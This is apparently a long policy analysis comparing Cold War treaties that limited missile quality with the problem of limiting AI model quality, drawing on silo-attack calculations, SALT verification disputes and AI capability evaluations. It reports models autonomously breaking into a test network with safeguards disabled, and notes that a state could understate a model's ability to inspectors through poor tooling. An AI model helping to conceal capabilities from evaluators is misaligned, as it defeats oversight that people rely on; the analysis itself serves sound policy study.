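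Bunn and Tsipis accepted the official estimate of Soviet accuracy and still found the danger exaggerated. With a CEP of 250 metres, two perfectly reliable warheads have an 86 per cent chance of destroying a silo. If only three missiles in four work, the chance falls to 72 per cent, and mild fratricide reduces it to 65. If accuracy, reliability, yield and silo strength are all somewhat worse for the attacker than expected, it falls to 45. These estimates assume that each warhead's error is independent. If a faulty model of the Earth's gravity sends a whole group of warheads 280 metres to one side, the chance drops to 31 per cent. Adding a third warhead at each silo would raise the 45 per cent chance only to 57, and the attacker would use 1,000 warheads to destroy about 250 of the defender's.

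Better accuracy could remove many of these doubts, which were about the missiles of the early 1980s. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that if the CEP halved again, to about 125 metres, an attack would destroy more than 80 per cent of the silos, even with some fratricide and bad luck. The last version of the SS-18, which entered service in 1988, had a CEP of 220 metres, but its larger warheads made up part of the difference. The Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBM launchers in both 1980 and 1990, so it gained much of the ability that Nitze had feared without adding launchers, but about ten years later than American intelligence had reported.

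### The forces that silo attacks could not reach

The Congressional Budget Office projected that in the mid-1980s land-based missiles would carry about 15 per cent of the American force's warheads, with the rest on submarines and bombers. It estimated how many warheads of all kinds would survive a Soviet attack on the missile silos, submarine ports and bomber bases.

| American warheads surviving | Surprise attack | Attack after a crisis had put forces on alert |
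|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s, about 55% of ICBMs destroyed | 6,452 | 10,112 |
| 1990, about 90% of ICBMs destroyed | 4,653 | 8,121 |

The agency estimated that 1,000 warheads from Poseidon submarines could destroy about three quarters of Soviet industrial targets. Even the worst case in the table leaves more than 4,000 warheads.

Attacking the bombers and the silos together would also have been difficult. Bunn and Tsipis point out that only missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach bomber bases before the alert aircraft took off, and those missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos. ICBMs took about half an hour to arrive, so the United States would have had more than 15 minutes after the first explosions at the bomber bases to launch its own ICBMs. The attack on the silos would also have killed or injured 20 to 40 million civilians, so Soviet leaders would have had little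 reason to expect restraint in return.

Which side was ahead depended on the index used. One index, counter-military potential, divides yield to the power of two thirds by the square of the CEP, and so follows the kill-probability formula closely. Washburn reports that Tsipis put the United States at 22,000 on this index in 1974 and the Soviet Union at 4,000. The Soviet Union was ahead in equivalent megatons, an index that leaves out accuracy. Nitze emphasised throw weight and the forces each side would have left after an exchange. In the Congressional Budget Office's scenario of a surprise attack in the mid-1980s, the two sides would be left with similar numbers of warheads, but the Soviet Union would have more than three times as many equivalent megatons. It is hard to see what a Soviet leader could have done with that margin while thousands of American warheads remained at sea. Kieninger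 records that Kissinger had made a similar point to the Senate in 1972, saying that extra power did not necessarily bring "usable political strength".

Nitze replied that perceptions matter even if nobody would risk the war. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, partly agreed. In 1978 he called the vulnerability of Minuteman "unpleasantly real" but Nitze's scenarios "highly implausible". The archives weaken Nitze's argument further. It depends on Soviet leaders feeling confident in a first strike, but Soviet planners had test results showing that the missiles were less accurate than Americans believed. Political leaders may not have studied those results, and they could see that Americans were worried. Still, Podvig found no evidence in the documents that a first strike was a Soviet aim. In 1980 the Soviet Union shelved a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy.

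The Soviet force was more exposed than the American one. In 1979, about 40 per cent of its silos could withstand no more than 150 psi of blast pressure. Podvig estimates that only about 300 of its 1,398 ICBMs would have been available to retaliate after an American first strike. American intelligence expected about 650 to survive, so Washington did not know how large its advantage was. Even with that knowledge, an American president ordering a first strike would have had to accept retaliation by about 300 missiles, many with several warheads.

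In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the new American missile, the MX, in existing Minuteman silos. Each MX carried ten warheads, which made its silo a much better target than a Minuteman silo. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that the Soviet Union could use 200 warheads to destroy 77 of 100 MX missiles, carrying 770 warheads, if it fitted its largest single-warhead missiles with its best guidance systems.

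## How have treaties limited the quality of weapons?

Governments were limiting the quality of weapons half a century before SALT. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships. It also barred any new battleship from displacing more than 35,000 tons or carrying guns with a bore of more than 16 inches. For cruisers, which were smaller and faster, the limits were 10,000 tons and 8 inches.

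### Warships between the wars

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A government that laid down a replacement battleship had to tell the others its displacement and main dimensions. Foreign navies could roughly check the dimensions, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, but weight was harder to judge from outside. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs, and British dockyard staff discovered that it was well over 10,000 tons. After leaving the naval treaties, Japan hid the calibre of the guns on two new battleships by labelling the 18-inch guns as 16-inch. American intelligence did not establish the truth until after the war.

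None of the five countries built a battleship with guns above 16 inches while the treaty was in force, but their designers looked for advantages elsewhere. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies built many at or near the maximum size it allowed. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the total tonnage of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. Japan then designed the Mogami class, with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, and the United States responded with cruisers carrying fifteen 6-inch guns. After the treaties lapsed, Japan refitted the Mogamis with 8-inch guns.

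Some of the most important improvements were in weapons whose performance the treaties did not restrict. Japan developed an oxygen-fuelled torpedo with a range of more than 20 kilometres. The Washington treaty limited the size of aircraft carriers but not the aircraft on them, and by 1941 those aircraft could sink battleships. Navies would probably have developed better aircraft even without the treaties, but limits on ships and guns could not preserve a naval balance that had come to depend on other weapons.

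### Whole types of missile defence

The ABM Treaty of 1972 banned entire types of weapon. Each side could keep a small number of fixed interceptors on land, but neither could develop, test or deploy missile defences at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. According to *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, the negotiators chose these types because any of them might become the basis of a nationwide defence. The two sides also agreed not to build launchers that reload rapidly or interceptors that carry several independently guided warheads.

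Each side checked the other's compliance mainly by satellite. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide anything from them in ways that would impede verification, and a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, discussed suspicious activity. The radars that guide interceptors made checking much easier because they were so large. In May 1969 several American agencies had predicted in a study, now in the National Security Archive, that the United States could monitor fixed interceptor launchers with high confidence if a treaty also limited their radars. In 1983 the United States found by satellite that the Soviet Union was building an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although the treaty allowed new ones only on the edge of the country, facing outwards. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

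The treaty permitted research, and both countries continued it, but American spending fell sharply. According to *SALT Implications of BMD Options*, a paper on ballistic missile defence from about 1980, the United States spent $800 million a year (in 1980 dollars) on developing these systems in the late 1960s and just over $100 million a year by 1980. Soviet spending seems to have grown slowly throughout. The paper attributes the American decline to the SALT process, though the United States had also concluded that its one missile-defence site had little military value.

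A limit on quality can therefore reduce work that it allows, but perhaps on only one side. The ABM Treaty also blocked a "layered" defence that American engineers had proposed. The design depended on interceptors that each released several homing vehicles, and the treaty banned even testing such interceptors. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Nuclear explosions

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. These were fairly easy to detect, since an explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. The treaty still allowed underground explosions, which were harder to identify because small ones can look like earthquakes on a seismometer. Testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

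The ban still restricted what engineers could learn. They could no longer explode a weapon above a missile silo to find out what pressure the silo would survive, or explode several in quick succession to measure fratricide. This is one reason the calculations about silo attacks remained so uncertain.

American officials disagreed about whether arms control should limit weapons technology. At a White House meeting in June 1969, General Royal Allison, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that a ban on MIRVs or MIRV tests would mean controlling technology, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable. Gerard Smith replied that arms control made no sense without controlling technology, and gave the Limited Test Ban as an example, according to minutes from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

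In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, slightly less than the yield of the W62 warhead. Seismologists can estimate an explosion's yield from the size of the tremor, but the relation between the two depends on the rock. The hard rock at the main Soviet test site transmitted stronger signals than the rock in Nevada, so formulas based on Nevada tests overestimated Soviet yields. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. The two sides settled the dispute only after each had measured an explosion at the other's test site in 1988. A 1990 protocol then allowed such measurements regularly.

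A ban on all tests would have avoided arguments about yield but would have required detecting very small explosions. A history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) records advice, given after Nikita Khrushchev's fall in 1964, that better intelligence and expected progress in seismology would probably allow the United States to relax its demands for verification. The Soviet Union proposed a complete ban in June 1974, but the United States rejected it as unverifiable and also objected to its escape clauses (Firmage and Henry, *Vladivostok and Beyond*, 1975). The United States and Russia signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

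### Catching MIRVs at the test range

A flight test can show how many warheads a missile carries, which satellite photographs of a missile in its silo can't. The part of the missile that holds the warheads turns towards one aim point, releases a warhead, then turns towards the next and releases another. Radars can follow each warhead's path. Listening stations can also pick up telemetry, the radio signals that carry measurements from the missile to engineers on the ground.

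In July 1968 American intelligence agencies reviewed which limits on Soviet missiles they could monitor. They found, Kieninger reports, that they could detect MIRV flight tests but could not later tell which missiles carried MIRVs. The United States first flight-tested MIRVs four weeks after the review.

In the 1969 study, analysts expected to detect a Soviet MIRV programme at least a year before the missiles were ready for use. They assumed that Soviet engineers would test the missiles over their full range, which most experts considered essential. They were less confident about submarine missiles, and put the chance that the Soviet Union could develop MIRVs for them undetected at 50 per cent. They would have no means of detecting the deployment of either kind.

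If a ban on tests began early, neither side would have a MIRV that its commanders trusted, and monitoring the test ranges would be enough to verify the ban. After a full series of tests, a country could install the warheads in closed silos, where only inspectors could detect them. The United States was due to have completed 14 of its 52 planned tests by 1 June 1969. The study called the programme a "wasting" asset in negotiations because each further test made an offer to stop less valuable. It also warned that if the two sides kept testing during the talks, verification might become too difficult for them to agree on a ban.

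Some officials thought a MIRV ban would be unverifiable no matter when it began. Soviet tests in 1968 and 1969 show that detecting a test did not always reveal its purpose. SS-9 missiles had carried three warheads on seven successful flights, and American analysts could see the warheads separate. They had seen no sign that the missile could aim each warhead independently, but they couldn't tell whether Soviet engineers were working towards that.

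A country could also prepare to break a ban without testing anything forbidden. The 1969 study suggested that the United States might deploy its new, larger missiles with single warheads, so that it could add MIRVs quickly if the agreement collapsed. It acknowledged that the Soviet Union might see this as cheating, or respond with preparations of its own.

A ban on testing limits a weapon's quality only if engineers need the tests, which is not true of every weapon. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima had never been fully tested, because its design was simple enough for its makers to trust. A missile that must release several warheads accurately after flying thousands of kilometres is much harder to trust untested.

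### How SALT II turned tests into rules

By the time of SALT II both countries had MIRVs in service, so the negotiators based the counting rules on flight tests of each missile type. If a type had ever been tested with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. The Soviet Union had also tested the SS-18 with a single large warhead, but an SS-18 with one warhead counted toward the MIRV ceiling the same as one with ten.

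Firmage and Henry had called an earlier form of this rule, agreed at Vladivostok in 1974, "an indirect qualitative limitation". The rule overstated the number of missiles with MIRVs, but it removed most of the benefit of lying about a particular silo. For two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the negotiators went further and counted every silo as MIRVed. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* had listed 120 SS-11 launchers at the two fields in 1972.

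The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* contains several other limits on quality. The last column below gives the main evidence available to the other side.

| Quality | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads per ICBM | No more than the type had carried in tests by May 1979: four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19, ten for the SS-18 | Warheads released in flight tests |
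| Weight of each warhead on existing MIRVed ICBMs | No lighter than the lightest already tested on that type | Flight tests and telemetry |
| New types of ICBM | One per side, which had to be a light missile | Flight tests and telemetry |
| Size of existing silos | No more than 32 per cent above the original volume | Satellite photographs |
| Heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles | Visible differences from bombers of the same type without them | Satellite photographs |

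The negotiators had to guard against tests that taught engineers something without technically breaking the rule. The American Trident C-4 submarine missile was designed to carry eight warheads. In tests it had released at most seven, but it had gone through the motions of releasing eight. The treaty listed it with seven. For tests after 1 May 1979, the treaty counted each such manoeuvre as a release, whether or not a warhead came off.

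The two sides also had to decide when a modified missile became a new one. An ICBM was new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw weight differed from the old type's by more than 5 per cent, if it had a different number of stages, or if it switched between solid and liquid fuel. Each side could adjust its one permitted new missile during development, but had to finalise the design by the 25th test launch, or by the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. After that, the 5 per cent rule applied to that missile too.

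The silo rule corrected a mistake in the 1972 agreement, which had let silo dimensions grow by 10 to 15 per cent without making clear whether this meant the depth, the diameter or both. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so a 15 per cent increase in diameter raises its volume by 32 per cent (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32). If the depth also grows by 15 per cent, the volume rises by 52 per cent. SALT II limited the increase in volume to 32 per cent and let each side choose how to divide it between depth and diameter.

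### Disputes over size and secret test data

The best-known dispute about the 1972 agreement concerned the SS-19. The United States defined a heavy missile as one significantly larger than the biggest existing light ICBM, but the Soviet Union had never accepted that definition. The biggest light ICBM was the SS-11, with a volume of 69 cubic metres, and its replacement, the SS-19, had about 100. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), which was strongly critical of Soviet conduct, reports that the State Department nevertheless found no violation.

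This was a failure of drafting, since American intelligence had measured the SS-19 well enough. SALT II finally defined a heavy missile as one heavier than the SS-19, so the SS-19 itself counted as light.

Encrypted telemetry was a more serious problem, since it could prevent measurement altogether. Soviet engineers encrypted data from tests of the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile that the SALT agreements did not limit. The SS-20 used the first two stages of the SS-16, an ICBM. According to the Heritage Foundation, American analysts later decoded the signals and concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. If fuel replaced the ballast, the SS-20 could reach intercontinental range. SALT II partly addressed this problem by banning the production, testing and deployment of the SS-16.

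The treaty's rule on telemetry was a compromise. Each side could encrypt its signals unless this impeded verification of the treaty. But a country that could not read a signal would have trouble proving that the signal contained relevant data, and a detailed complaint would show its rival which signals it could read. The 1969 study had warned that using intelligence to document a violation could damage the source of that intelligence.

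The worst arguments over new types came in the 1980s. The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as its one new ICBM and described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the SS-13 from the 1960s. The Reagan administration replied that the SS-25's throw weight differed from the SS-13's by more than 5 per cent, and that this made it a second new type. Moscow disputed the American figure for the SS-13's throw weight. The administration also accused the Soviet Union of encrypting telemetry that the United States needed to check the treaty. In 1986 Reagan stopped using SALT II as a standard for American forces.

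The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty removed much of the ambiguity. With a few exceptions, it banned encrypting telemetry and required each side to give the other recordings of its test data. This took more cooperation than SALT II, under which each side mostly relied on what it could intercept.

### When a limit on quality could be checked

Limits on quality worked best when an improvement required a conspicuous test or a large, visible structure. MIRVs had to be tested in flights over thousands of kilometres, and a missile defence needed huge radars. But an AI developer can test a model inside a closed building.

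Complete bans were also easier to monitor than ceilings. The 1969 study estimated that the Soviet Union might deploy 100 to 300 mobile ICBMs before American intelligence detected them, and that even then an exact count would be very difficult. Under a complete ban, a single mobile launcher would prove a violation. The study added that any serious deployment would require practice launches to train crews and build confidence in the missiles, so a treaty should ban those too.

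Where a complete ban was unachievable, the two sides needed a threshold that both could measure. The limits on missile size and explosive yield caused years of argument because they lacked an agreed definition or method of measurement. Each side also needed access to the evidence, which for telemetry meant a promise from the other side not to hide it. The limit had to take effect before the forbidden improvement was ready, and each side needed enough warning to respond if the other went ahead.

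Accuracy met almost none of these conditions. Engineers could do much of the work on guidance systems in laboratories, and there was no obvious threshold at which to set a ban. SALT II did not count a missile as new because its guidance had changed, so the improved SS-19 remained the same type even though it was more accurate. American intelligence overestimated the SS-19's accuracy for years because accuracy was hard for outsiders to measure.

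At the White House meeting in June 1969, Laurence Lynn of Kissinger's staff asked what would happen if Soviet engineers tested an existing missile to repair a fault and improved its accuracy at the same time. Spurgeon Keeny, of Smith's agency, agreed that this could slowly weaken an agreement. But he thought the SS-11 could never become accurate enough to threaten silos without a new re-entry vehicle, which Smith's proposal would have barred the Soviet Union from testing.

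In 1975, Firmage and Henry proposed limiting the number of missile tests of all types. A quota would have slowed every improvement that depended on flight tests, so inspectors would not have needed to measure accuracy. The quota would also have left each side with fewer tests to confirm that its existing missiles still worked. SALT II restricted the number of test launchers but set no annual quota on flights.

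## Why might one better AI model outweigh many weaker ones?

In the missile calculation, 12 original warheads could still match three improved ones. A better AI model may have a greater advantage, because it can complete tasks at which a weaker model fails every time. Refitting missiles also took years, whereas the owner of a better model can copy it to every suitable chip at little cost and without any change that a satellite can see.

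### Tasks that a weaker model never completes

The clearest example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute's researchers built to test whether a model could find its own way into a network whose design had been reviewed by security specialists. Building it took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its designers did not plant a weak route for models to find, although they had done so in earlier test networks.

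The institute tested three OpenAI models, of which GPT-5.6 Sol was the oldest.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had no human help, but the conditions favoured them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the institute had disabled the safeguards that limit hacking by the public versions. Nobody was defending the network during the runs, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended.

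GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row don't prove that it would always succeed, but a streak that long would happen less than one time in twenty if its true success rate were below 78 per cent. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded, but the newer model cost about 60 per cent less. A state with GPT-6 Astra could therefore match a rival with GPT-6.2 Astra by spending two and a half times as much. A state with only GPT-5.6 Sol might be unable to match that rival at any level of spending, because Sol had no successful runs, although a limited number of failures can't rule out success after thousands of attempts.

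Other tests suggest that some failures are more than bad luck. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs a model six times on each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would fail all six runs on only one task in 64.

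Six failures are weak evidence that a model can never do a task. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail six times in a row more than half the time. GPT-5 may therefore be able to solve some of the tasks in the "never" third with enough attempts.

Results on ordinary paid work show a large gap too. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting.

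Fable 5.2 would produce about 413 acceptable results on 1,000 such projects, and the 2025 agent would produce 25. The 2025 agent would have to attempt more than 16,000 projects to match that, and someone would have to find and throw away the failures. Even then, the results would help only a customer who doesn't mind which projects succeed, not one who needs a particular project finished.

The ranking of models also changes with the task. GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, scored about 21 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, half Fable 5.2's score. AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for other companies' models, so these tests don't show which laboratory has the better model overall.

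### Measuring the gap in working hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR paper, proposed a measure that covers many tasks at once. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

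In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model a year ahead of its rival could complete tasks about ten times as long.

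METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as one long task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could each take one. A typical long task is fixing a complicated program in which each repair exposes a new fault, and the next step makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A longer time horizon therefore reflects an ability that extra copies of a model don't automatically add, though teams of agents may be able to provide some of it.

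The pace of improvement is better established than the horizons. METR often has only a few human completion times for a task, and sometimes only an estimate. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace.

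Each doubling of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, does not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tenfold lead over a rival could therefore be a small or large gap in ability, depending on the two models' time horizons.

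### Copying and concealment

A finished AI model is a file that can be copied quickly. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about a minute. Refitting Soviet missiles was far slower. Five years after MIRV deployment began, fewer than half of Soviet ICBMs had MIRVs, and the less accurate version of the SS-19 stayed in service for four years after the improved version arrived.

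The number of chips still limits how many copies can run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so DeepSeek-V3 needs at least nine of them just to hold its weights. An owner with 9,000 H100s could load at most 1,000 copies, each handling many requests at once. If a better model is larger, the same chips will run fewer copies of it. Recent upgrades have not always required this trade-off. Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, and reports that the newer model produces text up to 30 per cent faster.

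Copying a model also takes much less time than putting it to good use. An army or intelligence agency would have to connect it to its systems, check that it worked there and teach people when to rely on it. This could take months or years for the first model, but later upgrades should be faster because they could often use the same connections.

When a data centre's owner replaces GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6.2 Astra, the building, power lines and cooling equipment stay the same, so the upgrade can't be seen from outside. The improved SS-19 missile was also hard to tell from the old one, but Soviet engineers had to test it in flight, where American radars could track it.

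Even people with access to a model can misjudge it, as some did with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, attributes part of the confusion to there being two versions. Some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint, a copy saved before development was complete, and found it about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The April version was much better. A checkpoint normally has the same number of weights as the finished model, so an inspector who counted the chips needed to run each version would have seen no difference.

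Measuring a model's quality takes time as well as access. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a new model, with about 1,000 runs and people checking for cheating. Its staff must first choose tools that let the model perform well, since poor tools would make the model look weaker than it is. A state that wanted to hide a model's ability from inspectors could deliberately choose poor tools.

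### When smooth progress looks like a jump

A test that records only success or failure can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model must complete all 50 steps of a task and has the same chance of success at each.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A developer could improve the model steadily and see it fail almost every time, then soon afterwards succeed almost every time. The figures are only an illustration, because real models can often notice a failed step and try again. Zero Energy may still have produced this kind of jump, because the headline result for each run was whether the model had solved the network.

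A wider set of tests shows a more gradual difference between the same models. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test them on FrontierCyber, a collection of 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 per cent), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 34 (15 per cent).

Partial scores can also show progress before a model first succeeds. On its earlier test networks, AISI measured the average number of attack steps each model completed. Epoch AI reports that on one of these networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

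Even smooth progress in AI can produce a sudden jump in what an attacker achieves, because an intruder who completes 49 steps out of 50 may still not control the network. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale measures how much better one AI model is than another, the way degrees measure how much hotter one day is than another. Test scores can usually rank models, but a small rise in score may reflect a huge gain in ability or a trivial one. Lewis points out that for a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success at all would be transformative, and a higher success rate would matter much less.

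The distinction affects forecasts. If ability improves smoothly, a rival whose model is slightly worse will probably pass the same threshold soon afterwards. The size of the jump in a pass-or-fail test is a poor guide to how long the leader will be the only one past the threshold.

### Mythos and the two halves of a cyberattack

To break into a computer system, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and reached different conclusions about the two skills.

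To measure exploitation, the group combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Similarly, in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview could often turn a known flaw into full control of a program, which earlier models could rarely do.

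The model's practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their software with the model. Some of the increase may have come from the extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

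The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is an unusually hard case because so many people and programs have searched it for mistakes. Other users reported that the model was better than its predecessors at judging which flaws were serious and raised fewer false alarms, which saves human reviewers a lot of time.

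These findings support the case for quality more in exploiting software vulnerabilities than in finding them. Many copies of a weaker model can search different parts of a program at the same time, so their lower quality matters less when finding vulnerabilities.

A seven-month lead over the trend is substantial, but it doesn't mean the trend has broken. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the advance to a larger model and the time that had passed, but argues that it still crossed a dangerous threshold. If size explains much of the advance, a ceiling on training compute could have slowed it, which weakens the case that such a ceiling is irrelevant to quality.

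### From a better score to a stronger state

A better model gives a state a strategic advantage only if it lets the state do something to a rival that the rival can't prevent, survive or answer in kind. Zero Energy was a simulated company network with no one defending it, whereas real defenders can disconnect machines, change passwords and restore data from backups. Military networks may also be better protected, and some are not connected to the internet.

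The new models could also help defenders. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported to Anthropic's programme that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year of security testing in less than three weeks. If older models are already good at finding flaws, a state without the best model could repair many of its weaknesses before someone used a stronger model to exploit them. But it would have to repair them quickly, and many organisations take months to install updates. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos were widely available, repairs would have to be much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

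But Zero Energy is a reason not to rely too much on preparation. Its designers followed many computer security best practices, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed their work, yet two models still broke in. The institute's chief executive had expected the network to last much longer, according to Constantin.

Many strategic decisions also depend on judgement that is difficult to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can use the results for training. Kinniment and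 colleagues report that models are also improving at work that is harder to score, so a weakness in judgement may not last.

By the late 1980s Soviet missiles could destroy most of the American Minuteman missiles in their silos, but thousands of American warheads would have survived on submarines and bombers. Similarly, an AI model that could break into any company network might do enormous damage to a rival's economy and still leave its nuclear forces able to retaliate. On Gessert and Cover's scale, such a model would clearly be an improvement that the other side must match or counter. It would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it could also disable the rival's nuclear forces, or if the rival's leaders would rather give in than use them.

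## How far can more copies make up for a weaker model?

A state whose best model is weaker than its rival's can still run more copies if it has enough chips. Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that average a little less than a word. Suppose a state owns 100,000 chips, and each produces 1,000 tokens a second across all the copies it serves. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task with tools such as a code editor. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, the state could run 2 million agents at once (100,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50).

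These are round numbers for illustration, and a chip usually produces fewer tokens when it runs a bigger model. But at any given speed, twice as many chips run twice as many agents. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million AI chips. At the same rates, five million chips would run 100 million agents.

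### An exchange rate between copies and quality

If a task has 300 steps and a single mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes the task 74 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.74). A less reliable model can make several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts needed for a 74% chance |
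|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 74% | 1 |
| 99% | 4.9% | about 27 |
| 95% | 1 in 4.8 million | about 6.5 million |

With 2 million agents, the owner of the 99 per cent model could put 27 of them on each task and work on about 74,000 tasks at once. The owner of the 95 per cent model would need every agent to attempt the same task more than three times.

The formula assumes that attempts fail independently and that a checker recognises the one that worked. Suppose the checker passes one bad result in 100. With the 99 per cent model, 84 per cent of the results that pass are good. With the 95 per cent model, about 48,000 bad results pass for every good one, and further attempts don't improve that ratio. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which faulty software tests limited the gains from repeated attempts in this way, so the best number of attempts was often small.

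If the 95 per cent model can check each step at once and try it up to three times, it gets stuck on only one step in 8,000 and completes the whole task 96 per cent of the time. It does about 5 per cent more work, rather than millions of times more. But the model must be able to undo its mistakes. An agent writing a program can do this by deleting a faulty line, but an intruder who sets off an alarm may not get a second try.

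### Trying again

Software repair is a favourable case for repeated attempts, because tests can show whether a program works. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) gave 500 repair tasks to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. The model solved 67.0 per cent of them with a single attempt. With eight attempts at each task, at least one was correct on 79.0 per cent of tasks, a share researchers call coverage.

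A system without access to the final tests then chose one repair per task. It used further model calls to reject doubtful repairs and compare the rest in pairs, and solved 76.4 per cent of the tasks. A cheaper version solved 76.2 per cent for $1.10 a task. Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 76.4 per cent for $1.05 a task, although in a separate test under different conditions. Here, extra attempts made up for a weaker model at about the same cost.

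The gains soon levelled off, and sixteen attempts raised coverage only to 79.2 per cent. If every attempt at every task had had an independent 67 per cent chance of success, eight attempts would have covered more than 99.9 per cent of the tasks.

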